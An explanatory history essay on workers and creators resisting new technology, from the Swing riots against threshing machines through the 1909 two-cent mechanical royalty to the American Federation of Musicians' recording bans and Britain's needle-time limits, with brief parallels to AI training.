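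The Elham men expected severe punishment but got four days in jail, partly because a magistrate feared reprisals. Labourers elsewhere took the light sentence as approval. Within three months the movement had spread across southern England and into East Anglia, with threatening letters from an invented "Captain Swing". Crowds also demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief, the support parishes paid to people without enough work. Small farmers sometimes helped, hoping to pay lower tithes, a tax that went to the church.

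Griffin, using earlier historians' totals, reports 1,976 court cases, 644 prison sentences, 505 transportations and 19 executions. These punishments were far harsher than those at Elham and ended the mass rising, though labourers in some districts went on setting fires.

### Did threshing machines cause the riots?

The harvest was poor in 1830, revolution had broken out in France, and many labourers had lost access to common land. Any of these could explain the unrest. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the machines. Nobody had kept a register of them, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, from 1800 to July 1830, for advertisements that mentioned one. They added machines from official farming surveys and matched them all to riot records for 9,674 parishes.

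Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one. After allowing for population density, the share of people working in farming, distance from Elham and other differences, the economists found that each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, which is more than the parish average of 0.31.

This does not show that machines caused riots, because some other feature of a parish might have encouraged both, and farmers might have avoided machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected where farmers bought machines but should have had no separate effect on rioting. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew wheat mostly on lighter soils. A parish with entirely heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as one with no heavy soil, and it also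 had fewer riots between 1830 and 1832. Before 1830, heavy soil had made no clear difference to unrest. Using only the variation in machines that soil explains, they estimated that each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

That figure is too large to take literally. The advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement that mentioned one. Each recorded machine probably represents several others, which would inflate the estimate. The direction of the effect is more convincing, provided light soil did not encourage riots in some other way, perhaps by leaving wheat-growing parishes more exposed to the bad harvest.

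Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes near the main manufacturing towns with those farther away. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the nearer half, presumably because labourers there could look for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, on which poor families had once been able to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these last results suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on smaller samples.

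### Did the riots delay the machines?

In many districts, threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. Griffin calls this arguably the rioters' greatest success, and Hobsbawm thought the labourers' wrecking might have been the most effective of all, though they soon lost the wage increases they had won. *Rage Against the Machines* also reported, in the summary of its earlier discussion-paper version, that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. That finding is not in the 2020 article, so it deserves less weight.

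There were earlier delays too. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of wide use there until the late 1780s. In Wiltshire, most clothiers avoided gig mills and shearing frames for several years after 1802. Petitioners in 1816 recalled that Trowbridge had none during the war with France, but complained that they were now "Increasing Every Day". The delay lasted perhaps a decade.

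It is hard to know how much of this the rioters caused. Some farmers in 1830 left their machines out for the crowd to destroy, and magistrates recommended giving them up. If employers already had doubts about a machine, a riot may only have given them a reason to act. Hobsbawm said that nobody could separate the effect of the riots from that of the employers' doubts, but he credited the workers with taking the initiative.

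### Which side the state took

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that the machine-breakers lost because of who controlled the government. Rulers in earlier centuries often blocked labour-saving machines because they feared unrest among the workers who would be displaced. British governments gradually came to support the machines as merchants and manufacturers gained political influence and competition between countries made falling behind seem more dangerous than riots at home. The Luddites had little political power, so the state could use its army against them. On this view, a government more afraid of its workers might have stopped the machines.

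Hobsbawm had argued something similar in 1952. He thought innovators faced hostile public opinion, even among many employers, and prevailed "by means of the state". He supported this by comparing two governments. In the 1720s, ministers blamed clothiers for provoking the weavers and helped to arrange a settlement. In 1830 the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, reprimanded magistrates who advised farmers to stop using threshing machines, on the grounds that machines had the same right to legal protection as other property.

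The local delays limit this argument. The government backed machine owners in both 1812 and 1830, yet threshing machines stayed out of use for years in some areas, while Yorkshire's mechanised mills kept running. One likely reason is that the machines were worth more to mill owners than to farmers. Farmers could go back to hand threshing, and labour was cheap because unemployment was high. William Cobbett, a radical journalist, wrote after the riots that threshing machines did not pay. Even with the law on their side, some owners still had to decide whether a machine was worth the trouble.

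The riots also affected politics, which most labourers had not set out to do. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies between the elections of 1830 and 1831. They found that nearby riots led voters to choose more politicians who favoured parliamentary reform. In their interpretation, voters who had seen the violence feared revolution and wanted to prevent it. But radical politics was already strong in some places that rioted, such as Maidstone, and could have produced both the riots and the votes. The reformers' victory led to the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave more people the vote, though most farm labourers had to wait until 1884.

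## Painters against photography and composers against piano rolls, 1859 to 1909

Painters and composers, unlike English knitters and farm labourers, sell works that copyright can protect. French painters who tried to keep photography out of the arts got no help from copyright. American composers who wanted payment from the makers of piano rolls lost in court, then won a new right from Congress.

### Baudelaire and the photographers

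By the 1850s photography was a large commercial trade. In 1854 a Paris photographer, André Disdéri, patented the *carte de visite*, a small portrait mounted on card. Photographers took several exposures on one glass plate, printed them together and cut up the sheet, so a sitter could buy a set of portraits for much less than a painter charged for a single portrait.

The poet and critic Charles Baudelaire wrote only one piece of criticism on photography, according to the French study *Baudelaire et la photographie*. It was a chapter of his review of the 1859 Salon, the official Paris art exhibition, for the *Revue française*. Photographers had just secured a show of their own beside the Salon. Baudelaire called their industry "the refuge of all failed painters", those without the talent or energy to finish their training. In the same passage, which the Luxembourg magazine forum.lu (2015) quotes,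 he also blamed badly applied progress for impoverishing French artistic genius. He accepted photography as a servant of science and the arts, for uses such as recording crumbling buildings and old manuscripts. He knew the trade well through his friend Nadar, a caricaturist who had become a celebrated portrait photographer.

### The Mayer and Pierson case

French courts had to consider whether photography was an art because photographers were copying one another. The Paris studio of Mayer and Pierson sold portraits of famous people, and in 1861 it sued rivals for selling copies of its pictures, including one of the Italian statesman Count Cavour. The 1793 copyright law listed writers, composers, painters and draughtsmen, but not photographers. Although it did not list sculptors either, the highest court had protected a bust of Louis XVIII in 1814. Mayer and Pierson therefore had to persuade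 judges that a photograph was also a work of art.

The studio's opponents said that light and chemicals made the picture and the operator merely worked the apparatus. The studio's lawyers replied that a photographer chose the pose, the lighting and the viewpoint, so two photographers would make different portraits of the same person. The first court ruled against the studio in January 1862. The Paris appeal court reversed that decision in April, and the Court of Cassation, the highest court, upheld the reversal on 28 November.

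The judges were developing a new test. Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive of legal documents with commentary, describes an 1861 ruling in which the Bordeaux appeal court said that a work had to carry "the imprint of the personality" of its creator. The same phrase reappeared in the photography case. This test depends on what the maker contributed, so using a machine does not by itself decide whether a work passes.

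In 1862 Jean-Auguste-Dominique Ingres, perhaps the most eminent painter in France, signed a protest with other artists, including Hippolyte Flandrin and Pierre Puvis de Chavannes. They described photography as a series of manual operations that took some practice, and denied that its prints could ever compare with works of intelligence and artistic study. The French courts did not adopt this view, but the Court of Cassation left judges to decide whether each photograph was artistic enough for copyright, so later photographers still had to argue the point. The United States Supreme Court took a similar position in 1884, when it allowed copyright in Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde because the picture expressed the photographer's own conception.

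The painters would probably have gained little by winning. Without copyright, studios would have copied one another's celebrity portraits more freely, but they could still have taken photographs, and anyone who wanted a cheap likeness would still have gone to them. The petition defended the painters' standing and asked for neither a ban nor a payment. The painters had no obvious claim to a payment, because a photographer with a live sitter used nothing that a painter had made.

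### What happened to the portrait painters

Photography took over the cheaper end of portraiture. Painters of miniatures, the small likenesses that people wore or carried, lost most of their customers within a few decades. Some became photographers and others coloured photographs by hand. Baudelaire was describing this change of trade, with hostility, in his remark about failed painters. Fashionable portraitists fared better, since a large oil painting still showed that the sitter was rich.

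Painters also used photography. Eugène Delacroix, for example, drew from photographs of nude models. Nobody can say how much the camera contributed to Impressionism. Many people believe it pushed painters towards the style by taking over the job of recording a likeness. The dates fit, and the Impressionists held their first exhibition in 1874 in the photographer Nadar's former studio. But paint in tubes had also made it easier to work outdoors, and Japanese prints had shown painters other ways to compose a picture. Impressionism did little for miniaturists who had lost their trade, because most of the new painters were younger people with different ambitions.

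### Sousa and "canned music"

A player piano plays music from a roll of punched paper. As the roll moves, each hole lets air through to a valve, which makes the mechanism strike the matching key. In the first years of the twentieth century, the player piano briefly mattered more to American culture than the phonograph, according to *Music tells us of things we have not seen*, a study of the court case over piano rolls.

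John Philip Sousa, America's best-known bandleader and march composer, attacked the player piano and the phonograph in *Appleton's Magazine*. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (Sousa, 1906), he predicted that children would stop practising once families could hear music without effort, amateurs would disappear, and music teachers would lose their livelihoods. "Then what of the national throat?" he asked. "Will it not weaken?" He imagined soldiers marching to war behind a huge phonograph on an automobile, and complained that people were already buying fewer of the cheaper instruments.

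Towards the end of the article, Sousa raised the issue of payment. Companies could copy a popular march onto a cylinder, disc or paper roll and sell it across the country without paying the composer. He admitted that a copyright bill then before Congress had prompted the article, and that personal interest partly swayed him. He also threatened that composers who got no reward might stop writing or keep their music in manuscript, which would leave the machines with nothing new to play.

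*The Talking Machine World* (1906), a trade paper for the industry, complained that Sousa was "always talking about the great danger" of the machines and that the daily papers had not given him room enough. *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* (Warfield, 2009) notes that modern writers have called Sousa a hypocrite, since his own band made many recordings. The charge seems a little unfair, because a composer can sell recordings and still object when other people sell them without paying.

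At the congressional hearings on the bill that June, Sousa and the operetta composer Victor Herbert had told the committees that manufacturers were reproducing part of their brain and genius without paying a cent for it. In his article, Sousa describes an exchange in which an inventor of one of the machines was asked whether he could use Sousa's compositions without paying. The man replied, "Under the Constitution and all the laws of the land, I say Yes, decidedly!" He also confirmed that patents protected his own invention.

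### The company behind the lawsuit

American courts had already ruled against composers twice. In 1888 the songwriter Harry Kennedy lost a case over a piano roll of his song "Cradle's Empty, Baby's Gone", and in 1901 a court in Washington ruled the same way on wax cylinders. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), an article on a legal historian's blog, reports from the case file that one roll maker had paid Kennedy for a licence in 1882 and joined him in the suit. That company later became part of the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos, which kept paying songwriters although no court required it to.

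In 1902 Aeolian signed contracts with many of the main music publishers. The publishers promised it the right to make rolls of all their music if the courts decided that such a right existed, and in return Aeolian agreed to pay for a lawsuit to establish it. By 1906 Aeolian had spent $50,000 on legal fees, according to a pamphlet by Nathan Burkan, a lawyer on its side.

In the lawsuit, *White-Smith v. Apollo*, the music publisher White-Smith sued the Apollo Company for selling piano rolls of two Adam Geibel songs to which it had acquired the rights. FindLaw's text of the opinion identifies them as "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". Piano rolls made a better test than records because their holes, unlike a record's groove, looked a little like written notes.

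White-Smith still lost its case, *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*, at the Supreme Court on 24 February 1908. Justice William Day wrote for the Court that a copy of a composition was a written or printed record of it in notation that a person could read. Because people did not read piano rolls, he held that a roll was part of a machine and not a copy. Day accepted that manufacturers might be using music without paying for it, but said this was a matter for Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with the result only because of earlier decisions. He thought that in principle anything that mechanically reproduced the same collection of sounds should count as a copy, much as Sousa had argued.

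### How Congress arrived at two cents

Congress was already revising all of copyright law, so the composers did not have to persuade it to reopen the law. President Theodore Roosevelt had asked for the revision in December 1905, and the Librarian of Congress had held conferences with authors, publishers and others. The law professor Harry Henn traced the bills one by one in a study that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960).

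The first bill, in May 1906, would have given composers full control over mechanical copies. John O'Connell, who spoke for several New York makers of player pianos, told the June hearings that this would hand the music-roll business to one company. He said his clients would pay composers if every manufacturer could use the music on the same terms. The Senate committee reported in favour of the bill, with three members against, while the House committee reported against giving composers the new right. Both committees then put off a decision until the Supreme Court had ruled.

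After the ruling, Senator Reed Smoot asked the two sides to settle. Representatives of the songwriters, piano manufacturers and record companies agreed that anyone should be able to use a composition for a standard royalty. All accepted a flat rate of two cents except the record companies, which thought it too much for cheap records. Some publishers objected, and the congressional session ended in June 1908 without a bill.

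*The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909), by the House Committee on Patents, explains how the committee reached the final version. Its members thought it fair that composers should be paid, and at first intended to give them complete control. The hearings changed their minds. Aeolian's contracts, some of which the committee had seen, covered more than 80 publishers and all the music they owned or might acquire, for at least 35 years. If Congress created the right without conditions, it would pass from the publishers to Aeolian, and other makers of rolls would have little popular music to sell. The committee also had a contract showing that an Italian company, Fonotipia, was trying to form an international trust.

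The solution was a compulsory licence. A composer could keep the music off every machine by never allowing a mechanical copy, but once the copyright owner had made or permitted one, any other manufacturer could make its own version by giving notice and paying two cents for each copy. If Aeolian brought out a roll of a new song, Apollo could too. Manufacturers had to report their output every month under oath, and if one didn't pay, a court could triple what it owed.

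Some thought the Constitution did not allow a compulsory licence. The committee answered that composers were losing nothing they already had, because Congress was creating a new right and could attach conditions to it. The committee added that no other legislature had gone so far for composers. Austria allowed mechanical copying outright, and a British law of 1906 had stated that music rolls were not pirated copies.

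The House passed the bill on 2 March 1909, the Senate rushed it through in a night session on 3 March, and the president signed it the next day.

The fear of Aeolian may have been excessive. White-Smith's treasurer, Walter Bacon, said afterwards that rival manufacturers had greatly exaggerated the danger, and he blamed Aeolian for not coming to the hearings to defend itself. Burkan pointed out in his pamphlet that the contracts did not cover all popular music and left out sound recordings, though he gave the impression that Aeolian would at least have dominated player pianos. About ten years later the Federal Trade Commission investigated the company over price-fixing and other practices and ordered it to stop. The threat was probably real for piano rolls and much weaker for records, but Congress put both under the same licence.

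### What two cents were worth

The rate stayed at two cents until 1978. Henn reports that in 1909 people considered this about 5% of the manufacturer's price, which implies a price of around 40 cents. A bill of January 1909 would have set the royalty at 5% of what the manufacturer received, so the payment would have risen with record prices, although these may not have kept pace with other prices. A flat sum was easier to calculate, but only Congress could raise it.

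Inflation gradually reduced the value of the two-cent royalty. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index* lists an estimated 27 for 1909 and 196 for 1978, a rise of about 7.3-fold. The royalty would have had to be 14.5 cents in 1978 to match the buying power of two cents in 1909, but Congress raised it to 2.75 cents.

| Year | Royalty per song | Two cents of 1909, adjusted for prices | Royalty as a share of its 1909 value |
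|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2 cents | 2 cents | 100% |
| 1977 | 2 cents | 13.5 cents | 15% |
| 1978 | 2.75 cents | 14.5 cents | 19% |
| 2026 | 13.1 cents | 74.2 cents | 18% |

The royalty has never come close to recovering. Officials now adjust it for inflation every year, and the 2026 figure comes from the Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025). The rate will rise to 13.6 cents in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). Chris Castle, who writes on music policy, complains in *2 is the loneliest number* that Congress started in 1976 from a rate that had already lost value to inflation, and that every later rate has been based on it.

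These figures overstate the songwriters' losses in one respect. Record companies owed a royalty on each song, so they paid 24 cents for each copy of a twelve-song album, and the industry sold far more records in the 1970s than in 1909. But the licence also capped the royalty, because no record company had reason to pay more than two cents for a song that somebody had already recorded, however popular it was.

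### Who got the money

Under the Act, manufacturers paid royalties to copyright owners, who were often publishers. According to SongwriterUniverse's *Mechanical Royalty Rates Explained*, publishers and writers split the two cents equally. Aeolian's list of its best-selling rolls in April 1908 included only titles that had sold more than 25,000. At the new rate, 25,000 rolls would have earned the publisher and the writer $250 each. Before 1909, most manufacturers had owed them nothing.

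Sousa gained less from the right than people often suppose, because it applied only to music published and copyrighted after 1 July 1909. That excluded "The Stars and Stripes Forever" and his other famous marches. Courts later held that renewing an old copyright did not add the right. *Dream machine* says Sousa's music still earns royalties under the licence, but this can be true only of a few late pieces, because American copyright in music published before 1931 has expired.

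Manufacturers also benefited, because any company could now record any song that another had recorded, at a known price and without negotiating. Composers had won a payment but given up most of their power to refuse recordings. The same trade has come up again in Australia's 2026 proposals for licensing AI training.

The Act gave performers nothing. Sousa's article had been mostly about music teachers, dance orchestras and village bands, but the bill he supported protected only composers. The House committee stated that it did not intend to extend copyright to the rolls and records themselves, so a pianist who made a roll had no right to a share of its sales. The Act also let the owner of a coin-operated machine play music in public without paying the composer, unless customers had to pay to enter the room. A bar could therefore replace its pianist with a coin-operated piano, and the only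 royalty anyone owed was two cents for each song on the roll. A publisher's representative had told the committee that "penny parlors" full of such machines were good advertising for songs.

*Dream machine* points out that recording later created jobs Sousa had not foreseen, such as recording engineer and record producer. Those jobs mostly went to other people, and the musicians' union did not fight the record companies for a royalty on records until the 1940s.

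## Musicians and actors against recorded performance, 1927 to 1960

The American law of 1909 made record and piano-roll companies pay composers but gave performers nothing. Over the next forty years, recordings replaced much of musicians' live work. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union now campaigning over AI, first asked audiences to reject recorded music. When that failed, it stopped its members from making records and won new terms. After Congress outlawed those terms, it stopped its members from recording again.

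### Sound film and the theatre orchestras

Theatres hired musicians to accompany silent films. Leiter's *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953), a history that draws on the newspapers of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), counts 22,000 musicians in American theatre pits in 1926, nearly a fifth of the union's members. That year Warner Brothers introduced New York audiences to the Vitaphone, which played a disc in time with the picture. In 1927 Fox demonstrated Movietone, which put the sound on the film itself.

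Theatre owners could save a lot of money by replacing orchestras with recorded sound. An orchestra of 15 players at $60 a week each cost $46,800 a year. Sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000, so it could pay for itself in about four months, not counting running costs. Some owners bought out unexpired union contracts, and audiences mostly did not protest. Theatres employed more than 19,000 musicians in 1929, fewer than 14,000 in 1930 and around 5,000 in the years that followed. The Depression also eliminated jobs, but it cannot explain why those jobs never came back. In 1950 only 458 cinemas employed any musicians, down from an earlier 4,000.

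Sound films created about 200 new jobs for musicians, at $500 a week, and only the best players could get them. Hundreds of others travelled to Los Angeles to try, and some had to borrow money to get home.

Several union branches, led by St Louis, wanted musicians to refuse to record for films. Joseph Weber, the AFM's president, thought nobody could block a technical advance for good, and feared the studios would tempt the best players out of the union with guaranteed salaries. By 1931 he admitted that the union could no longer strike successfully, because theatres could carry on without musicians.

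### The Music Defense League

Weber hoped to win public support. From late 1929 the AFM bought advertising space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. Time described one advertisement in which a robot plucked a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The campaign argued that "canned music" debased the art, and avoided presenting the dispute as workers against machines. Exhibitors Herald World (1929), a cinema trade paper, reported that the union was spending half a million dollars, which it had collected from theatre musicians over 18 months.

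Early in 1930 the union launched the Music Defense League. People joined by signing a newspaper coupon opposing the removal of live music from theatres and posting it to the union. The union received more than three million coupons, and the campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years. But signing did not commit members to any action, such as boycotting talking pictures.

Leiter thinks the League slowed the loss of jobs a little. His evidence that the League kept up public interest in live music is weak. A New York newspaper reporter questioned six people, and five said they would like the orchestras back. Even if most people agreed, theatre owners had no reason to act on a preference that did not affect ticket sales. Newspapers were sympathetic, which Leiter attributes partly to the union's spending on advertising.

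The AFM then encouraged its branches to supply shops with free bands for a "Living Music Day", and more than 120 cities held one. In 1936 and 1937 branches picketed cinemas, and 200 musicians staged a sit-in at the RKO Palace in New York. None of this brought a lasting increase in theatre jobs.

### Musicians as makers of the machine

Records also threatened musicians' work in radio stations, hotels and bars. The union first tried to stop broadcasters from playing records by having "for home use only" put on each disc and encouraging test cases in court. Pennsylvania's highest court sided with the musicians, but in 1940 a federal appeals court held that an orchestra leader's rights in a performance ended when the record was sold. A station could therefore buy a record once and play it as often as it liked without paying the players.

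James Petrillo, who ran the Chicago branch and became the AFM's president in 1940, had been making a different argument since 1929. Most workers replaced by a machine had no part in making it, but musicians made the recordings that replaced them, so they could also refuse to make more. The union later contrasted recordings, which could be played repeatedly, with coal, which miners' customers could burn only once.

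Creators now say something similar about AI training, but the record companies may have been easier to pressure than AI developers are. The public wanted new songs, so the companies constantly needed new performances.

Petrillo banned recording by Chicago musicians for 18 months in 1937 and 1938, which cost them about $250,000 in wages. In 1937 the national union threatened to stop all recording and to strike against radio. The networks and their affiliated stations agreed to spend $2 million a year on staff musicians on top of the $3.5 million they already spent. The Department of Justice then advised that such agreements were illegal, and they lapsed in 1940.

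### The recording ban of 1942

In June 1942 Petrillo told the record companies that AFM members would stop recording on 1 August. He said he would accept records meant only for the home, but the companies had no legal way to control what buyers did with them. About 80% of records went to homes, 19% to jukeboxes and 1% to radio stations, so the union was stopping all recording by its members to block the fifth of records used outside the home. In a Gallup poll that summer, 73% of respondents wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo and 12% did not. The Department of Justice sued under antitrust law and lost, because the courts accepted that the case involved a labour dispute.

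The union made its first specific demand in February 1943, after senators had questioned Petrillo and he had promised to negotiate. It proposed that companies pay a fee on every record into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused to support people they had never employed. Local 802 AFM, the union's New York branch, calls the proposal novel because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by new technology.

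The record companies found ways around the ban. They recorded as much as they could in the weeks before it began, though DownBeat (2024) puts the shelf life of this stockpile at only about six months. They also reissued old records. Columbia had a number-two hit with a 1939 recording by the Harry James band after giving top billing to its singer, Frank Sinatra, who had since become famous. The ban did not cover singers, so companies recorded them with vocal groups instead of bands. Petrillo warned the leading singers that the union would remember this, and they agreed to stop.

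Other records came in from Mexico and Cuba, and a few musicians recorded secretly under names such as "Peter Piper". The British musicians' union helped the AFM by blocking exports to the United States. The ban was easier for companies to bear because a wartime shortage of shellac, the resin in records, already limited how many they could press.

### Why the companies settled one by one

Decca signed first, in September 1943. Capitol, which had released its first records only a month before the ban, followed in October, and nearly all the others then accepted similar terms. RCA Victor, Columbia and a division of the NBC radio network that made recordings for broadcasters held out. RCA Victor was tied to NBC and Columbia to CBS, and both companies feared that the union would demand the same payment from the networks.

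The holdouts took their case to the National War Labor Board, which dealt with wartime labour disputes. The union had beaten the antitrust suit by arguing that it was in a labour dispute, but now told the Board that there was none. The Board took the case anyway. In March 1944 its panel recommended ordering the musicians back to work without a royalty. In June the Board ordered them back, but told the two sides to negotiate how much employers should pay into a fund. The union refused to return.

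On 4 October President Roosevelt asked Petrillo by telegram to obey the Board. Petrillo had said in 1942 that he would lift the ban if the president requested it, but he now declined to give the remaining companies better terms than the others had already signed for. He told the Motion Picture Herald (1944) that giving in "would have benefited the companies commercially, and that's all". Roosevelt had said he would not seize the industry because the stoppage was not unduly impeding the war effort, and he took no further action.

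Competition between record companies ended the dispute. The government had raised the shellac quotas, and Decca, which had already signed with the union, was recording almost all the new songs. The violinist Jascha Heifetz left an exclusive arrangement with RCA Victor for Decca, and other stars looked likely to follow. RCA Victor and Columbia gave in on 11 November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began. The union had not needed to force every company to agree at once, because the companies that held out were losing songs and performers to Decca.

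The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one. For records above two dollars, it was 2.5% of the price. RCA Victor and Columbia also agreed that if the union struck against them again, their artists could record for other companies. Companies that rebroadcast recordings made for radio had to pay the players their standard wage again. This was an early form of residual, a payment made when a work is reused.

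Under the contracts, radio stations and jukebox owners could still play records without paying musicians, which had been the union's original grievance. The University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942* links the ban to the decline of big bands and the rise of vocalists. The ban probably hastened the change, but military service, petrol rationing and the shellac shortage were also hurting the bands.

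### The Lea Act of 1946

Petrillo's campaign on radio did more to turn Congress against him. In July 1942 he made NBC cancel concerts by the student orchestra of the National Music Camp at Interlochen, Michigan. He argued that any airtime for amateurs left less for professionals, but NBC replaced the students with a studio orchestra it already employed. The union also made stations pay for "standby" musicians when amateurs or outside players performed, and struck for 11 months at a station in St Paul, Minnesota, to make it hire more people. Joseph Maddy, who ran the camp, complained to the Senate.

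The Senate twice passed a mild bill to protect educational broadcasts. The House replaced it with a much harsher one, the Lea Act or "Anti-Petrillo Act", which President Truman signed in April 1946. The act made it a crime to pressure a broadcaster into hiring more people than it needed, paying for work nobody did, or limiting its use of records. The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

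Petrillo tested the law by calling a strike at WAAF, a Chicago station that employed three musicians and had refused to hire three more. A district judge ruled the Act unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it 5 to 3 in June 1947. The judge acquitted Petrillo early in 1948, finding that the government had not proved coercion. Even so, the union gave up standby fees, and the number of staff musicians at radio stations fell substantially. By 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians all year.

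Other unions used similar rules to protect jobs, and Leiter thinks the rules on the railways and in the building trades were worse. Petrillo attracted more hostility partly because broadcasters had a large audience and many newspapers owned stations. The dispute over schoolchildren gave broadcasters and newspapers an easy story, and Leiter considers its benefit to musicians negligible.

### Taft-Hartley and the ban of 1948

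The Republicans won Congress in November 1946, and in 1947 they passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which curbed unions. One section required unions and employers to share equal control of any fund that employers paid into for workers' benefit, and to spend the money only on employees of the companies that paid in. But the AFM controlled its recording fund alone, and gave much of the money to musicians who had never made a record.

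This time the musicians' strike was largely a response to Congress. At the end of October 1947, two months before the recording contracts expired, Petrillo told the companies that his members would never work for them again. "Now Congressmen, make a law to make us go to work," he had said. The ban began on 1 January 1948. The large companies had stockpiled enough material for several years, apart from new hit songs, while smaller ones were less prepared. Company spokesmen told a House committee that they were willing to keep paying royalties, but that the new law was the obstacle.

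Talks began in September, and the two sides signed on 14 December. They handed the money to an independent trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, whom the companies appointed, and gave the Secretary of Labor the power to appoint his successors. Rosenbaum had to spend it on free public concerts. Because the public was now the beneficiary, the rule about spending only on employees apparently no longer applied, and the government's lawyers approved the arrangement. Wages for recording stayed at the 1946 rate.

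### How the fund worked

The companies paid the new Music Performance Trust Fund between 1% and 2.5% of each record's retail price, with the rate depending on that price. Twice a year, Rosenbaum divided the money among the areas covered by the union's branches, largely following the old fund's methods. The branches used it to hire musicians for free concerts in places such as schools and veterans' hospitals. The old fund had received more than $4.5 million and paid for nearly 19,000 performances.

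A trumpeter who played on a record received a session fee, which from 1946 was $41.25 for three hours. Royalties went to a fund for musicians whom records had displaced, so he got none of that money, however well the record sold, unless a union branch hired him for a free concert. According to the American Federation of Musicians' own history, the fund was the largest single employer of live musicians in the world when it began.

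The union's voting system favoured this use of the money. In 1947 an estimated 32,400 of its 216,000 members made their whole living from music. No branch could send more than three delegates to the annual convention, so thousands of musicians in Los Angeles had no more votes than a few medium-sized towns combined. In the old fund's first allocation, branches received $10.43 per member, but the three largest got only $2 for each member beyond their first 5,000.

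Jay Berliner, a recording musician who joined the New York branch in 1961, gives a hostile account of the results in *Another Take on James Petrillo* (Allegro, 2016). He cites a 1956 *Reader's Digest* article, according to which the fund had spread $2,080,000 among 179,000 people in a year, an average of $11.60 each. He says most of them had other jobs. Sums that small could not make up for the loss of steady theatre or radio work. Leiter, writing earlier, was more sympathetic and attributed many of the complaints to disgruntled members.

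### The Los Angeles revolt

In the 1950s Petrillo extended the idea to television. Producers of filmed programmes had to pay 5% into a trust fund. Leiter says this was 5% of the income from leasing the films, while Berliner says it was 5% of the programme's budget. Berliner also says that by 1955, 80% of the shows covered had turned to recorded library music from overseas. If so, a payment meant to help musicians displaced by recordings was pushing producers towards recordings.

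That year the union also redirected to the fund a $25 payment that film musicians had received for each film sold to television. It negotiated larger contributions from the record companies, but no rise in basic pay. Los Angeles musicians were now giving up money they would otherwise have received. Each small-town member gained a few dollars, while a few thousand recording musicians each lost far more. According to Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, the smaller group had the stronger reason to organise.

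They began with lawsuits. In *Atkinson v. Superior Court In and For County of Los Angeles*, 22 musicians sued on behalf of about 2,400 current and former film studio musicians, claiming that the money going to Rosenbaum was their wages. The trial court ruled that it could not seize the money because nobody had served Rosenbaum with papers in California. The state's highest court ruled on the case in November 1957, and in June 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court (1958) dismissed appeals by the companies and the union. Rosenbaum had brought his own suit in New York, *Rosenbaum v. Melnikoff* (1958), asking the court to uphold the agreements.

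The trumpeter Cecil Read and others then founded the Musicians Guild of America. In July 1958 it replaced the AFM as the union bargaining for musicians who recorded for Hollywood producers. The Guild gave up the 5% payment in return for a guarantee of at least one recording session for every 13 episodes of a television series. Petrillo left the AFM presidency the same year. The AFM won back bargaining rights at the film studios in a 1960 election, and in 1961 the Guild agreed to disband.

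According to Berliner, the AFM's new president, Herman Kenin, promised that half the money due to the fund would go to the musicians who made the records. Members also gained the right to vote on their contracts, and recording musicians got a pension plan. The union settled the lawsuits for $3.5 million, though the musicians had sought $15 million. Berliner plainly dislikes Petrillo, but these concessions support his view that the recording musicians had a serious grievance. The fund still pays for free concerts.

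### Needle time in Britain

British musicians won a limit on how many records a broadcaster could play, which the AFM never achieved. The system, known as needle time, depended on a legal right that American record companies lacked. In 1933 a court upheld the Gramophone Company's claim against a Bristol café that had played its records in public without permission. The record companies then set up Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) to sell licences, which could limit the use of records as well as set a price. Cloonan (2016), in *Negotiating needletime*, reconstructs from the BBC's archives how the Musicians' Union used this licensing system.

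In 1935 the BBC, then Britain's only broadcaster, agreed to pay PPL £20,000 a year to play records for 14 hours a week on each station. The record companies wanted a limit because they thought people would not buy records they could hear for free. The Musicians' Union had no part in the contract, but in 1946 it reached its own agreement with PPL, in which PPL promised to reduce the BBC's hours. The BBC's allowance for its Home Service fell from 30 hours a week in 1947 to 22 by the third year.

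The union could influence both the BBC and the record companies because the BBC needed its members for live music and the companies feared a recording strike like Petrillo's. In December 1946 a BBC official warned colleagues about the union's links with the AFM. Senior people at the BBC also thought a public broadcaster ought to employ musicians. American stations had little reason to accept a limit, and the Lea Act made it a crime to force one on them.

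PPL also agreed in 1946 to pay the union 12.5% of its net income for the unnamed session players on records. As with the AFM's fund, the players did not get the money individually. The union spent it on live music, and PPL barred the union from using it to finance strikes against record companies.

The table gives the weekly limit on records for the BBC's national radio stations. The fees also covered other BBC services, including television.

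| Year | Hours a week | Fee for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 22 | £70,000 |
| 1964 | 75 | £335,500 |
| 1968 | 82 | £400,062 |
| 1978 | 127 | £1.12 million |
| 1984 | 162 | £5 million |

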